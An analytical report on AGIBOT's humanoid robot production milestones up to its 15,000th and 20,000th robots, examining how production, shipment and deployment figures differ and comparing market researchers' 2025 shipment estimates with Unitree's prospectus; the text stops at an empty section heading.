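# AGIBOT's 15,000th robot and the evidence on how its robots are made, sold and used

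## The announcement of 28 June 2026 and what it refers to

AGIBOT is a Shanghai company that makes robots, most of them humanoid, and the artificial intelligence (AI) that controls them. On 28 June 2026 it announced that it had produced its 15,000th robot. The robot was a G2, which has a human-like torso and two arms on a wheeled base. AGIBOT designed the G2 for factories and other workplaces.

AGIBOT (2026) named two people who attended the ceremony in its release. Yao Maoqing is a partner in the company and heads its embodied AI business. Li Long, who attended as a customer, runs the robotics business of Longcheer Technology, which designs and builds electronics for brands such as Xiaomi and Lenovo. Ye (2026) reported in the Xinmin Evening News article *智元第15000台具身机器人下线，国产人形机器人形成先发优势* that Li accepted the robot at the ceremony and that AGIBOT delivered it the same day to Longcheer's factory,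 where eight G2s were already working on a tablet-inspection line.

Yao presented the 15,000th robot as a milestone for AGIBOT's manufacturing and as a sign that the whole industry was moving toward "scaled deployment in real-world settings". The company said that growing from 1,000 robots to 5,000 took it from product validation to batch delivery, that the next 5,000 demonstrated manufacturing at scale, and that the latest 5,000 belong to a larger phase of production and use. In support, it cited the live-streamed trial at the tablet factory and a ranking by the research firm Omdia, which put AGIBOT first in the world for humanoid robot shipments in 2025.

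The 15,000 is a running total of the machines AGIBOT has finished since it began, whereas the trial involved eight robots and Omdia's ranking rests on an estimate of one year's shipments. Jungco (2026), in *AGIBOT Rolls Out 15,000th Robot, Reaching Historic Milestone*, retold most of the release for the technology site eWeek, but added that robot makers still have to demonstrate long-term reliability, cost-effectiveness, safety and usefulness across different workplaces.

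### The company

Deng Taihua and Peng Zhihui founded AGIBOT in February 2023. Both had worked at the telecoms company Huawei, according to a Reuters report that The Financial Express carried in October 2025. Deng is chairman and chief executive. Peng, the chief technology officer, already had a following in China for videos of home-built inventions, including a self-driving bicycle. The company's Chinese name is Zhiyuan, and some English-language coverage uses that name or the spelling AgiBot.

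AGIBOT's first robot, the Raise A1, appeared in August 2023, six months after the company was founded. It walked on two legs and stood about 1.75 metres tall. The company built only six prototypes that year, according to Securities Times' *继万台下线不到3个月 智元第15000台具身机器人下线*.

In August 2024 the company presented five models for commercial use and said it would start deliveries in October from a factory in Lin-gang, a free-trade area of Shanghai. It expected to send out up to 300 robots, 200 on two legs and 100 on wheels, as the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai's first humanoid robot factory prepares for delivery* reported at the time. On 16 December 2024 AGIBOT announced the official start of commercial mass production and put its total output so far at 962 robots, according to the industry site CNMRA. (Two starting dates are therefore in circulation. The history in Securities Times has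 volume production beginning in August 2024, four months before the official launch.)

AGIBOT describes its business as embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot body. China Daily's *Tech startup eyes cheaper robots, new applications* (2025) defines it more briefly as "AI integrated in physical hardware". A G2 robot takes in camera images and moves its arms, whereas a chatbot takes in and produces text. If the G2 misjudges a tablet's position by a few millimetres, the tablet may not go into the test machine. AGIBOT sorts the abilities such a robot needs into locomotion, interaction with people, and manipulation of objects, and its robots' jobs differ a good deal in which of these they require.

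### The A, X and G series

The A series consists of full-size humanoids that mostly walk on two legs. Its Chinese name is Yuanzheng, which English-language reports usually translate as Expedition. Robots Asia lists the A2 at 169 cm and 55 to 69 kg, depending on the version, and Gasgoo's *WAIC 2026* (2026) lists the flagship A3 Ultra of July 2026 at 174 cm. The A3 typically works in front of an audience, in showrooms, exhibition halls and live shows.

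The letter A indicates a robot's size but does not reliably show whether it has legs. The A2-W, an exception within the series, has two arms, rolls on wheels and does factory work. In August 2025 AGIBOT announced that nearly 100 of them would go to a car-parts plant in Sichuan, a sale that the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025) described.

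X-series robots, called Lingxi in Chinese, are half-size humanoids. AGIBOT designed the X2 to look approachable. It can hold a conversation, dance, guide visitors and give presentations, according to droids' newsletter article *AgiBot Has Produced 15,000 Robots. What Comes Next?*, which is based on an interview with Peng Chen, a business development director at AGIBOT. Buyers use such small humanoids for entertainment, teaching and customer guidance, which require little strength or precise handling of objects.

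The G series (Jingling, or Genie in English) is the industrial line. Each robot has a humanoid upper body on a wheeled base, which suits a factory's flat floor. At Longcheer, a G2 picks a tablet off a conveyor belt, inserts it into test equipment, and sorts it as sound or defective when the test ends. AGIBOT calls these robots humanoids, but some outside counts include only robots with two legs.

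AGIBOT also sells four-legged robots and cleaning robots, according to its May 2026 release, and it is unclear whether the 15,000 includes them. AGIBOT (2025) counted "mass-produced humanoid" robots when it announced its 5,000th in December 2025, and AGIBOT (2026) again counted humanoids when it announced its 10,000th in March. The June release refers only to "robots" and gives no breakdown by model. The change of wording may mean nothing, but the new count could be wider than the earlier ones, so "15,000 humanoids" is more specific than what AGIBOT announced.

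### Produced, shipped and deployed

Accounts of the milestone use the verbs "produced", "shipped" and "deployed", which refer to different quantities. A produced robot is finished and off AGIBOT's production line, whether or not anyone has bought it. A shipped robot has gone to a customer or distributor, according to the company's own count or a research firm's estimate. A deployed robot is installed at a site and regularly does its intended work.

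For any one group of robots, none of these numbers can be larger than the one before it. Some finished robots wait in stock, and others never leave the company. China Daily described 100 humanoids at AGIBOT's own training centre in early 2025, where they practised pouring tea and folding laundry so that the company could use recordings of their movements to train its AI. Those robots were in daily use, but no customer had received them. When a university buys an X2 to experiment on, the robot has been shipped to a customer but has not been put to work in a job.

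AGIBOT said in June that the robot had "rolled off the production line". The business news service Yicai described this in English as a delivery. Zhang (2026) wrote in *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* that AGIBOT "has delivered its 15,000th humanoid robot" and had "sold" its 10,000th in March. But the headline of Yicai's Chinese report from the evening before, *AI进化速递丨智元第15000台具身机器人下线* (2026), uses the verb *xiaxian*, "to come off the line". Yao's remark differs in the same way between the two English versions. It begins with "the rollout of our 15,000th robot" in AGIBOT's release and "shipping out the 15,000th robot" in Zhang's story. These look like two translations of one Chinese sentence.

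"Delivered" is correct for the single G2 that Li Long accepted. But a reader who learns that a company has delivered its 15,000th robot will conclude that customers have received 15,000 robots, and AGIBOT had not said so. Securities Times kept the future tense, reporting that the models coming off the line *will* go in batches to customers in China and abroad. The article in droids was the most careful on this point, saying that the figure is cumulative production, which differs from both shipments and active deployments.

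AGIBOT has not always distinguished production from shipments either. At the CES trade show in Las Vegas in January 2026, AGIBOT (2026) advertised "the shipment of 5,000 robots to date", four weeks after its 5,000th robot had come off the line. The claim could be true, since Omdia estimated 5,168 shipments for 2025, but the round number matches the production milestone. In March AGIBOT did distinguish robots produced from robots in use. It wrote that "a significant portion" of its first 10,000 robots was already active in real-world environments, implying that the rest were not, but it gave no figure. By October it was publishing production and shipments separately, with 20,000 robots produced by September and 9,700 shipped in the first half of the year, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

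Another figure in Zhang's story shows how much the choice of verb matters. AGIBOT expected to deliver more than 1,000 robots by the end of 2026 to semiconductor production, car-parts makers, logistics and warehousing, and commercial services. It had just built about 5,000 in three months. The forecast may cover only new bulk orders, and "more than" sets no upper limit, but the number is small beside the company's output. It doesn't support the impression that 15,000 robots are on production lines, which a quick reading of the June headlines might give.

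### Two discrepancies in the coverage

The first concerns the customer. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026) gives the robot's destination as a Nanchang factory owned by a company called "Hprose". Nearly every other detail in that article matches Ye's account of Longcheer. In both, the G2 arrived at a Nanchang plant in December 2025 for stress tests, then joined a testing process abbreviated MMIT, and by May eight of the robots covered the whole tablet-inspection section. Securities Times and Zhang also name Longcheer, and the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) places the June trial at Longcheer in Nanchang. AGIBOT's release does not identify the receiving factory, but the only customer it names at the ceremony is Longcheer's Li Long. The factory is the same one, and "Hprose" is most likely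 a mistranslation of Longcheer's Chinese name.

The other discrepancy is the claim that all 15,000 robots have wheels, which has circulated under the name of the trade publication The Robot Report. The publication's article, *AGIBOT produces 15,000th robot, marking a milestone in embodied AI deployment* (2026), does not say this. It describes the milestone G2 as wheeled, and a photo caption refers to AGIBOT's "semi-humanoid robots". The claim appears in a repost, TechOrbit's *AGIBOT تنتج الروبوت الـ15 ألفًا.. قفزة في الروبوتات الصناعية*, which reproduces a one-sentence summary with the words "15,000 wheeled semi-humanoid robots" and credits The Robot Report. The sentence probably came from the summary that the publication's news feed sends out with each article, but a repost is weak evidence of who wrote it.

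AGIBOT's own breakdown of its first 10,000 robots shows that the 15,000 cannot all be wheeled. Gasgoo's *First 200 Robots Officially Roll Off Line* lists 2,126 robots of the A series, 5,008 of the X series and 2,909 of the G series. Even if every robot AGIBOT built between March and June was a wheeled G model, the G series would total just under 7,900. Counting the whole A series as wheeled too, which greatly overstates the number of wheeled robots, brings the total to about 10,000. The remaining third are half-size X robots, which dance and greet visitors.

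### The evidence beyond the announcement

Other kinds of evidence are needed to establish how many of the 15,000 robots were sold and what buyers do with them. AGIBOT's production figures are the most direct record of its output, but outsiders can do little to check them. Market researchers estimate shipments but disagree about which machines to include. Revenue and prices help to show whether customers paid, which is some sign that they wanted the robots, but not whether the robots did useful work. That requires evidence about the robots themselves. Published experiments test how they learn tasks under controlled conditions, the trial at Longcheer put eight of them on a working production line for six days, and reports from shops, theme parks and factories cover many more places in much less detail. Forecasts of demand are weaker evidence because they concern robots that nobody has built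 yet, but some earlier forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

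## AGIBOT's own production figures

AGIBOT has announced five production milestones with dates precise enough to calculate its average production rate between them. Each rate is the number of robots built between two milestones divided by the number of days.

| Robot | Date | Days since previous milestone | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000th | 6 January 2025 | | |
| 5,000th | 8 December 2025 | 336 | 12 |
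| 10,000th | 28 March 2026 | 110 | 45 |
| 15,000th | 28 June 2026 | 92 | 54 |
| 20,000th | 24 September 2026 | 88 | 57 |

These are calendar days, weekends and holidays included, so output on a working day was higher.

### How firm the dates are

All five dates come from AGIBOT. Two news sites giving the same date confirms what the company announced, but it is not independent evidence that a particular robot left the production line that day.

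Sources agree on when AGIBOT reached the first two milestones. Gasgoo dates the 1,000th robot to 6 January 2025, and the company history in AGIBOT's *Who We Are* also puts it in January. AGIBOT announced the 5,000th on 8 December 2025. The next day Qiao, in *AgiBot's 5,000th Robot Rolls Off Production Line*, reported that the company's Shanghai factory had built it on the 8th.

Sources disagree on when the 10,000th robot was produced. OFweek's *AGIBOT Rolls Out Its 10,000th Humanoid Robot* (2026) dates its production to Saturday 28 March and Peng Zhihui's announcement to Monday 30 March. CnTechPost's *Chinese startup Agibot reaches 10,000th robot production milestone* dates the production to the Monday, and Gasgoo uses both dates in one article. The breakdown by model supports the earlier date. It adds up to 10,043 robots, and the extra 43 are about one day's output at the time, so the 10,000th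 had probably left the line before the announcement. The two-day difference hardly changes the averages, but it explains why Gasgoo and Zhang could both write that the 15,000th robot followed in "less than three months", when it was produced exactly three months after 28 March.

The date of the 20,000th robot is the least certain. Le Fil Robotique's *AgiBot livre son 20 000e robot* (2026), citing the Chinese technology site Pandaily, reports that AGIBOT handed it to the theme-park operator Chimelong on 24 September, but it may have been finished earlier. In October Peng said only that it had rolled out in September, according to Gasgoo's *AGIBOT Reports Nearly RMB 2 Billion in H1 Revenue* (2026). If it left the line a week before the handover, the last average in the table would be 62 robots a day instead of 57. AGIBOT delivered the 15,000th robot on the day it came off the line, which suggests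 that the company times its milestones to within a few days of its ceremonies.

The later coverage is also weak evidence on whether the total includes four-legged and cleaning robots. In October Global Times described the 20,000 as humanoid robots, and so did Le Fil Robotique. Both are journalists' paraphrases, but they make it more likely that the definition stayed the same.

### One large jump, then a plateau

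In March 2026 AGIBOT wrote that production between the 5,000th and 10,000th robots had been "more than 4×" faster than in the previous phase. This was a slight exaggeration. Based on the exact dates, production rose from 11.9 to 45.5 robots a day, or 3.8 times. AGIBOT rounded the first period to about one year and the second to about three months, which would make the increase fivefold, but the second period lasted three months and 20 days.

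The company's claim that this was an "exponential growth curve" has held up much less well. In exponential growth, output multiplies by the same factor over each equal period. If production had sped up by the same factor again, the next 5,000 robots would have taken about 29 days. They took 92, and the 5,000 after that took 88.

AGIBOT claimed in June that the 15,000th robot "further extended this acceleration". That was true in a narrow sense, because the daily average had risen by about a fifth. But some of the rise probably came from the Lunar New Year, which fell in the December to March period and closes most Chinese factories for a week or more. The average rose by another 5% from June to September, but that is too small a rise to be sure of, because the date the 20,000th robot was finished is uncertain. Output has been more steady than accelerating since March 2026, at close to 5,000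 robots a quarter.

The jump seems to have come late. China Daily reported that in March 2025 the Lin-gang factory was making more than 15 robots a day, although the company had planned for 100 a month. AGIBOT had built just over 1,500 by then. To reach 5,000 by 8 December, it needed to average about 13 a day, weekends included, so output can't have grown much for most of that year. The rise to 45 a day must have happened around the end of 2025 or early in 2026. CnTechPost reported that AGIBOT reached 10,000 a quarter ahead of schedule, which suggests that the speed of the increase surprised the company.

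Running totals are easy to misread as annual ones. Wallstreetcn's *Agibot Pulls Ahead of Musk This Time* (2026) stated that AGIBOT had completed 10,000 robots less than three months into the year. At that winter's average rate, about 4,000 of them were completed in 2026. In the same article, Wang Chuang, a partner and senior vice president at AGIBOT, said the total might reach 100,000 by the end of 2027. To get there from its 20,000th robot, AGIBOT would have to make about 173 robots a day, three times its rate in summer 2026.

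### Which robots AGIBOT was building

AGIBOT published a breakdown by series at 5,000 robots, and Gasgoo reported one at 10,000. Subtracting the first from the second gives the number of robots in each series built between December 2025 and March 2026.

| Series | First 5,000 | First 10,043 | Built in between | Share of those |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (full-size) | 1,742 | 2,126 | 384 | 7.6% |
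| X (half-size) | 1,846 | 5,008 | 3,162 | 62.7% |
| G (wheeled) | 1,412 | 2,909 | 1,497 | 29.7% |

The first 5,000 were split fairly evenly among the three series. In the second batch, almost two robots in three were half-size X models.

Volume production began in August 2024, so the first 5,000 robots took about 16 months. Over that time AGIBOT built an average of 109 A-series, 115 X-series and 88 G-series robots a month. Between December and March it built about 106 A-series, 875 X-series and 414 G-series robots a month. The X series accounts for about 70% of the increase in monthly output. Production of the A series, the full-size humanoids, did not speed up. It may have slowed, since the 16-month average includes the difficult first months and AGIBOT was probably building more than 109 a month by late 2025. One possible reason is a change of model, because AGIBOT launched the A3 in mid-February.

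A half-size robot has smaller motors and less material than a full-size one, and probably takes less work to build. Counting every robot equally therefore makes the acceleration look larger than the underlying growth in manufacturing. The G series, which AGIBOT sells for factory work, is better evidence of industrial growth. Its monthly output rose almost fivefold.

None of the robots AGIBOT chose for its ceremonies belonged to the X series, which made up half of the first 10,000 robots. The 10,000th was an A3, the 15,000th a G2 and the 20,000th an A3 Ultra.

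AGIBOT gave no breakdown with the 15,000th robot, and the reports of the 20,000th contain none either, so the published totals don't show whether manufacturing also reached a plateau. If the company moved back toward larger machines after March, the same 5,000 robots a quarter would require more parts and assembly work, and manufacturing could have grown while the total rose at a steady pace. If the share of small robots kept rising, the same number would require fewer parts and less assembly work, and manufacturing could have shrunk.

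Production figures depend strongly on a robot's size and type, as the even smaller robots made by an AGIBOT subsidiary show. AGIBOT controls Swancor, a materials company whose robotics business, PrimeBot, launched two consumer robots on 20 September 2026 for companionship at home, teaching and video recording. Yicai's *China's Swancor Hits Limit Up as Robot Output Reaches 10,000 Units* reported that PrimeBot had made 10,000 of them by 8 November, seven weeks after their launch. AGIBOT had taken more than three years from its founding to make 10,000 humanoids. PrimeBot relied on contract manufacturers, including Lens Technology. When it reached its 5,000th robot, its co-president, Gao Quanzhong, said that one came off the line every two and a half minutes and that daily output exceeded 200, which fits a working day of a little over eight hours. The next 5,000 took 14 days, or about 357 a day.

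Swancor announced these robots as its own production. AGIBOT's total of 20,000 can include very few of them, because the consumer models had been on sale for only four days when AGIBOT delivered its 20,000th robot. If AGIBOT ever adds them to its total, later milestones will not be comparable with those in the table.

### From hand-tuned robots to batches

According to its own timeline, AGIBOT set up its Shanghai manufacturing base in January 2024. It planned to have made nearly 1,000 robots at its plant in the Lingang Fengxian Industrial Park by the end of that year, according to *Shanghai rolls out mass production of commercial humanoid robots* (2024), a notice from the city's science and technology commission (STCSM).

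Executives later described this period as chaotic. Wang told Wallstreetcn that going from the first robot to the 200th was the company's "darkest hour". AGIBOT could not fill the many orders that came in after the August launch. The production line had almost no standard procedures, each finished robot differed from the last, and engineers had to adjust every machine's settings individually. Building more robots made things worse because repairs took up the team's time. By the end of 2024, AGIBOT had sent research staff to the factory floor more than 150 times, counting each person's posting separately.

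The production record fits this account. AGIBOT had made 962 robots by mid-December 2024 and took three weeks to reach 1,000, a rate of fewer than two a day from a line that had supposedly just entered mass production. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Chinese robot start-up Agibot launches mass production* reports that some people in the industry said mass production of humanoid robots has no clear boundary. This may be why AGIBOT's history has two starting dates, in August and December.

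After the first 200 robots, the main obstacle moved from the production line to the suppliers. Peng told Wallstreetcn that AGIBOT could not find makers of core components who could deliver reliable parts in batches. Suppliers that managed an order for one or two hundred robots failed when orders reached the thousands. The shortage affected joints, batteries, multi-fingered hands and reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast rotation into slower, stronger movement. AGIBOT responded by developing parts with its suppliers and rewriting the procedures for making and testing them.

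More than 70% of the components now come from the Yangtze River Delta, the industrial region around Shanghai, according to Zhang Shaozheng, AGIBOT's general manager of manufacturing. AGIBOT did not specify whether this share is by number of parts or by value, and the two could differ widely because a joint costs far more than a bracket. The region already had a large electric-vehicle industry, and Zhang told China Daily that its motors and gearboxes had made it possible to produce humanoids in volume so soon. Peng described a "half-hour supply circle", in which core suppliers must be able to respond to a request within half an hour, though the parts may take longer to arrive. AGIBOT calls the whole system "Chain A" and describes it as the first standardised supply chain for robots of this kind.

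### One part of the G2

The most concrete account of how AGIBOT raised output concerns a single component. Yao Maoqing told Yicai that the supplier of a key G2 part had a first-pass yield below 60%, meaning that fewer than 60% of its parts passed inspection without rework. AGIBOT stationed a quality engineer there for more than three months. The yield rose to over 95% and the supplier's production capacity grew fivefold, according to Zhang's report.

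First-inspection failures fell from more than 40 in every 100 parts to fewer than five. Each failure takes up a worker's time, a test station and often new material, so cutting failures by a factor of eight frees capacity even if the supplier buys no new machines. The fivefold growth may refer to parts started, in which case the number that passed first time grew about eightfold, or to good parts, in which case it already includes the improvement in yield.

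A robot cannot leave the line until every part is there, so one weak component can hold it back. If a robot needed ten different parts and each had a yield of 60%, a complete set would pass the first time in fewer than one in 100 attempts. With yields of 95%, it would pass about six times in ten. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a company might place an engineer at one supplier for three months.

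The case has limits as evidence. Yao named neither the part nor the supplier, and an executive explaining a successful expansion has an incentive to pick the best example. The yield of finished robots would be more informative, but neither Yao's example nor AGIBOT's releases on the 5,000th, 10,000th and 15,000th robots includes it. Even with a yield just above 95%, up to one part in 20 needs rework or replacement.

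### Factories, testing and automation

At the end of 2024, AGIBOT released footage of production at the Lingang Fengxian plant. Workers took components from storage, assembled them into larger units and tested those units. Next came ageing tests, which usually involve running equipment for long periods so that weak parts fail before delivery. The last stage was a performance test. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce reported that AGIBOT's own robots worked beside people in the storage and component-testing areas.

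AGIBOT planned a second Shanghai factory for 2025 and aimed for a capacity of 10,000 robots a year, according to China Daily. By March 2026, Peng was describing two plants with separate roles. A pilot factory tests new processes and assembly sequences, and a mass-production factory uses the ones that work. This addresses the problem Wang described, because engineers no longer have to solve a new design's problems on the line that fills customers' orders.

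Automation is clearest in the production of joint modules, which combine a motor and a gearbox to move one joint. AGIBOT has dedicated lines that assemble these modules automatically and inspect every one, according to OFweek. Joints suit automation because a robot needs many of them and they are similar. AGIBOT has also worked with suppliers on powder metallurgy, which involves pressing metal powder into a mould and heating it until it becomes solid. This can produce a complicated part in one piece, which reduces machining and cost.

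People probably still do much of the final assembly. A China Daily reporter saw engineers assembling robots in Lin-gang in early 2025, when output was about 15 a day. OFweek's 2026 account mentions automatic assembly only for the joints. AGIBOT has not said what share of the assembly work machines do, so the evidence supports calling joint production automated, but not the whole factory.

AGIBOT opened its southwest China base in Chengdu's Pidu district on 22 May 2026. The first 200 robots came off the line that day, including A2s, A3s and X2s. The plant has lines only for the A and X series, and Gasgoo put its capacity at several thousand robots a year. Its effect on AGIBOT's total output is hard to see so far. Even 3,000 robots a year would be about eight a day, but AGIBOT's average rose by only two or three a day between the spring and the summer. Chengdu was either running well below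 capacity or making robots that Shanghai would otherwise have built.

### The claim of 100,000 a year

AGIBOT puts its "order-driven" capacity at more than 100,000 robots a year, a figure that OFweek reported in March and Gasgoo in June. In summer 2026 it was producing robots at a rate of about 21,000 a year, roughly one fifth of that capacity.

The gap has two possible explanations. "Order-driven" means that AGIBOT builds robots in response to orders, so if it really could make 100,000 a year, demand limited output to roughly 20,000. Peng's remark at the March ceremony that manufacturing "is no longer a bottleneck" fits this explanation. Alternatively, the 100,000 may be a nominal figure, perhaps an estimate of what suppliers and contract manufacturers could provide given time to prepare.

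The second explanation fits the evidence better. The plants AGIBOT has described have targets of 10,000 a year in Shanghai and several thousand in Chengdu, which add up to much less than 100,000. The company has already exceeded those targets, so it must have expanded in Shanghai beyond its 2025 plan, but that doesn't imply a fivefold reserve. Yao's description of his work also makes idle capacity seem unlikely. In June he said he spent most of his day coordinating deliveries, securing supplies, and dealing with quality control and engineering changes.

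### What the total leaves out

A running total of finished robots doesn't show how many are still in stock, and it can include robots that engineers are still working on. The 10,000th robot is an example. On the day AGIBOT announced it, Peng told Wallstreetcn that the A3 had "not yet reached the stage of batch shipment" and that many of its software functions were unfinished. Wang added that the first batch had only just come off the line and still had many problems to solve. AGIBOT delivered its first A3s to customers about two weeks later, according to GMT8 Press' *Zhiyuan Expedition A3 has completed the first batch of customer deliveries globally* (2026).

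The competitor Unitree (2026) stated that it made more than 6,500 humanoids in 2025 and delivered more than 5,500 to end customers, a difference of about 1,000, or 15% of output. AGIBOT's stock of unshipped robots has to be estimated. Its milestones imply that it built about 5,000 robots in 2025, and it said it had shipped over 5,100, according to Xu, in *AgiBot shipments top 5,100 in 2025*. The milestones imply that it built roughly 9,100 in the first half of 2026, and AGIBOT cites 9,700 shipped. These figures would mean that it shipped everything it built plus several hundred older robots. But the research firm IDC put shipments for the same half-year at just over 8,600, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), which would mean that several hundred robots went into stock. The production estimates are rough because they assume a constant rate between milestones, and the two shipment counts for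 2026 differ by more than the change in stock that either one implies.

AGIBOT also doesn't mention returned or retired robots in its milestone announcements. The 20,000 total is cumulative, so it still includes any that customers sent back or AGIBOT dismantled for parts. The robots from 2024, which engineers had to tune one by one, are the most likely to have gone out of service. They make up only about 5% of the total, but the number of retired robots will grow as newer models wear out.

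The total also doesn't show whether anyone uses the robots. Writing about the 20,000th robot, Le Fil Robotique noted that the figures come from the company and don't include how many robots are in continuous use, how often they are available or how much people control them remotely. Nine months earlier, Wang had told Qiao that mass production was "just the starting point" and that the real challenge was whether customers kept using the robots after a single event or demonstration.

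In October 2026 AGIBOT introduced Worken, a measure that could fill part of this gap. It combines the number of active robots, the hours they work autonomously and a ratio for how efficiently they produce output. The company is trying it out at several sites, including hotels, the Chimelong park and Longcheer's production lines. Gasgoo's report on the launch includes no results. Even a count of active robots, published with each production milestone, would show how many of the robots produced are in use.

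## Estimates of shipments by market researchers

Market researchers try to estimate how many robots went from AGIBOT to customers or distributors, which the company's production totals don't show. They sell detailed reports to investors, manufacturers and suppliers, and publish a few headline figures, which the highest-ranked robot makers quote in their publicity. The widely quoted estimates for humanoid robots come from Omdia, IDC, Counterpoint Research and Smart Analytics Global.

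Market researchers usually combine three kinds of information. They ask the robot makers, whose answers are detailed but hard to verify unless the company publishes audited accounts. They check with suppliers, because the supply of parts limits how many robots a company can build. If a robot has 25 joints and the only supplier of its joint modules delivered 250,000 modules, the maker can't have built more than 10,000 robots. They also interview buyers and distributors, who know how many robots they received, but researchers reach only some of them and have to estimate the total from their answers. When a maker supplies its own total, a research firm has little reason to replace it with an estimate, so a single ranking can mix company figures with outside estimates.

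The firms' public summaries contain little information about this mixture. Counterpoint Research (2026) credited its figures to its own humanoid robot research service without explaining how its analysts collected them. Smart Analytics Global's *Humanoid and Quadruped Robot Shipments to Grow 73% CAGR Through 2030* lists the contents of the firm's reports, such as shipments, wholesale revenue and average prices, but no data sources. IDC at least defines what it counts. In *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*, Tarre (2026) described the category as machines with a human-like or semi-human form, typically with a torso, a head and two arms, and included robots on wheels.

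### Four estimates for 2025

Market research firms published nearly the same figure for AGIBOT's 2025 shipments, but their totals for the whole market range from 13,000 to 18,000 robots.

| Firm | All makers | AGIBOT | Unitree | AGIBOT's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omdia | 13,000 | 5,168 | 4,200 | 39% |
| IDC | 18,000 | 5,200 | 5,000 | 29% |
| Counterpoint | 16,000 | 5,000 | 4,300 | 31% |
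| Smart Analytics Global | 16,400 | not given | 5,600 | not given |

The only exact figure in the table is 5,168, which AGIBOT (2026) announced on 8 January. TechNode reported Omdia's figure for Unitree, and IDC's numbers come from Tarre and CGTN. The makers' unit numbers in the last two rows are calculated from percentages. Counterpoint gave the two makers' shares, according to Robotics and Automation News. Smart Analytics Global counted nearly 53,000 humanoid and four-legged robots together, 31% of them humanoids, and gave Unitree 34% of the humanoids.

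AGIBOT's estimated market share depends mostly on how many of other makers' robots a research firm counts. Omdia's total leaves about 3,600 robots for makers other than AGIBOT and Unitree, and IDC's leaves about 7,800. IDC credited Leju, Booster Robotics and Noetix with around 1,000 each. (Tarre calls the last two Accelerated Evolution and Songyan Dynamics, after their Chinese names.) But neither Booster nor Noetix appears in Omdia's top six, which Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) lists as AGIBOT, Unitree, UBTECH, Leju, EngineAI and Fourier. Both companies are best known for child-sized humanoids, so Omdia may have required a minimum size or level of ability. It may also have underestimated their shipments.

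Counterpoint put Tesla fifth with nearly 5% of the market, or close to 800 robots, while IDC found that Tesla's humanoid was still in internal testing. Counterpoint probably counted robots that a company builds for its own use. That may be why it called its total "installations", but it used the same number for shipments. In August 2026 it forecast 50,000 shipments for the year and described this as growth of 210%, which implies about 16,100 shipments in 2025. The word "installations" therefore doesn't mean that analysts had found 16,000 robots at work.

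### The dispute of January 2026

Omdia's ranking put AGIBOT almost 1,000 robots ahead of Unitree. UBTECH, a Shenzhen company that makes humanoids for factories, came third with 1,000. AGIBOT's figure is exact, while the other two are round numbers, so Omdia probably received a total from AGIBOT and estimated its rivals' totals. Omdia also published the ranking very soon after the year ended. TechNode wrote that shipments for 2025 were "expected to reach" about 13,000, which suggests that part of the total was a projection.

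On Thursday 22 January IDC published its own ranking, again with AGIBOT first and Unitree second. Unitree responded the same day in a statement on its website. Unitree (2026) complained of a month of misinformation about its shipments and said it had never before disclosed any sales data for 2025. It reported that it had delivered more than 5,500 humanoids to end customers in 2025, and that its orders were higher than its deliveries. It said these were all "pure humanoid robots", excluding its two-armed models on wheels, and advised against adding different types of robot together for comparison.

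Two days later, Caixin's *Unitree Defends Robot Sales as Rival Claims Market Crown* (2026) attributed the dispute to the industry's lack of common standards. Companies did not agree on what "mass production" meant, and some definitions of embodied AI included robotic arms and wheeled machines. AGIBOT maintained that it ranked first, citing IDC, and said it also led the world in full-size humanoids, with 1,300 delivered.

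Omdia estimates that AGIBOT shipped 5,168 robots in 2025 and Unitree shipped 4,200, but AGIBOT may have shipped fewer robots with legs than Unitree did. The wheeled G series made up 28% of AGIBOT's first 5,000 robots. If its 2025 shipments had the same mix, about 3,700 of them had legs.

Unitree's own count of 5,500 legged robots exceeds AGIBOT's shipments by about 300 if AGIBOT's wheeled robots are included and by about 1,800 if they aren't. Unitree had a fair point about mixing types of robot, but the disagreement over how many robots it had delivered was more important.

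### Unitree's unit sales as a check

Unitree soon had to publish more detailed figures because it applied in March 2026 to list its shares in Shanghai. A prospectus is stronger evidence than a statement on a website, since the company and its advisers are legally responsible for its contents, and auditors examine the accounts. According to Unitree's *招股说明书* (2026), the auditors compared samples of recorded sales with contracts, dispatch notes, customs documents and customers' receipts, and they contacted or visited customers. They were checking revenue, not counting robots, but a company would find it hard to invent robot sales without also inventing revenue.

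Unitree produced 3,701 humanoids and sold 3,551 in the first nine months of 2025, according to the filing's figures cited in *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business* (Hernández Dalas, 2026). Sales averaged nearly 1,200 a quarter over that period. Omdia's estimate of 4,200 for the year would leave only about 650 for the last quarter, so it was almost certainly too low.

Unitree sold 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), and 410 of those in 2024, according to Shopifreaks' *Unitree files for $610M Shanghai IPO as humanoid robot sales surge* (2026). It launched its first humanoid in 2023 and sold very few that year, which leaves about 5,200 for 2025, some 300 fewer than the 5,500 it said it had delivered.

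Accounting rules may explain the gap. Unitree records the sale of a custom-built robot only after the customer has tested and accepted it. An online sale counts once the customer confirms receipt or a set number of days has passed. Some robots delivered in late December would therefore appear in 2026 sales. Unitree also supplies some dealers on consignment and records those sales only when the dealer resells the robot. If consignment robots make up much of the gap, Unitree's claim that all 5,500 had reached end customers was overstated.

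Unitree's 5,200 recorded sales almost exactly match the shipments that Omdia and IDC credited to AGIBOT. Across all types of robot, the two companies were close to level in 2025, and which one led depends on whether one compares shipments or recorded sales. Unitree was clearly ahead in legged robots. Smart Analytics Global's figure of about 5,600 for Unitree is close to the company's own claim and may be based on it.

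The prospectus warns that industry statistics are not fully comparable, because their sources count differently. It also describes Unitree as first in the world for humanoid shipments.

### What counts as a humanoid

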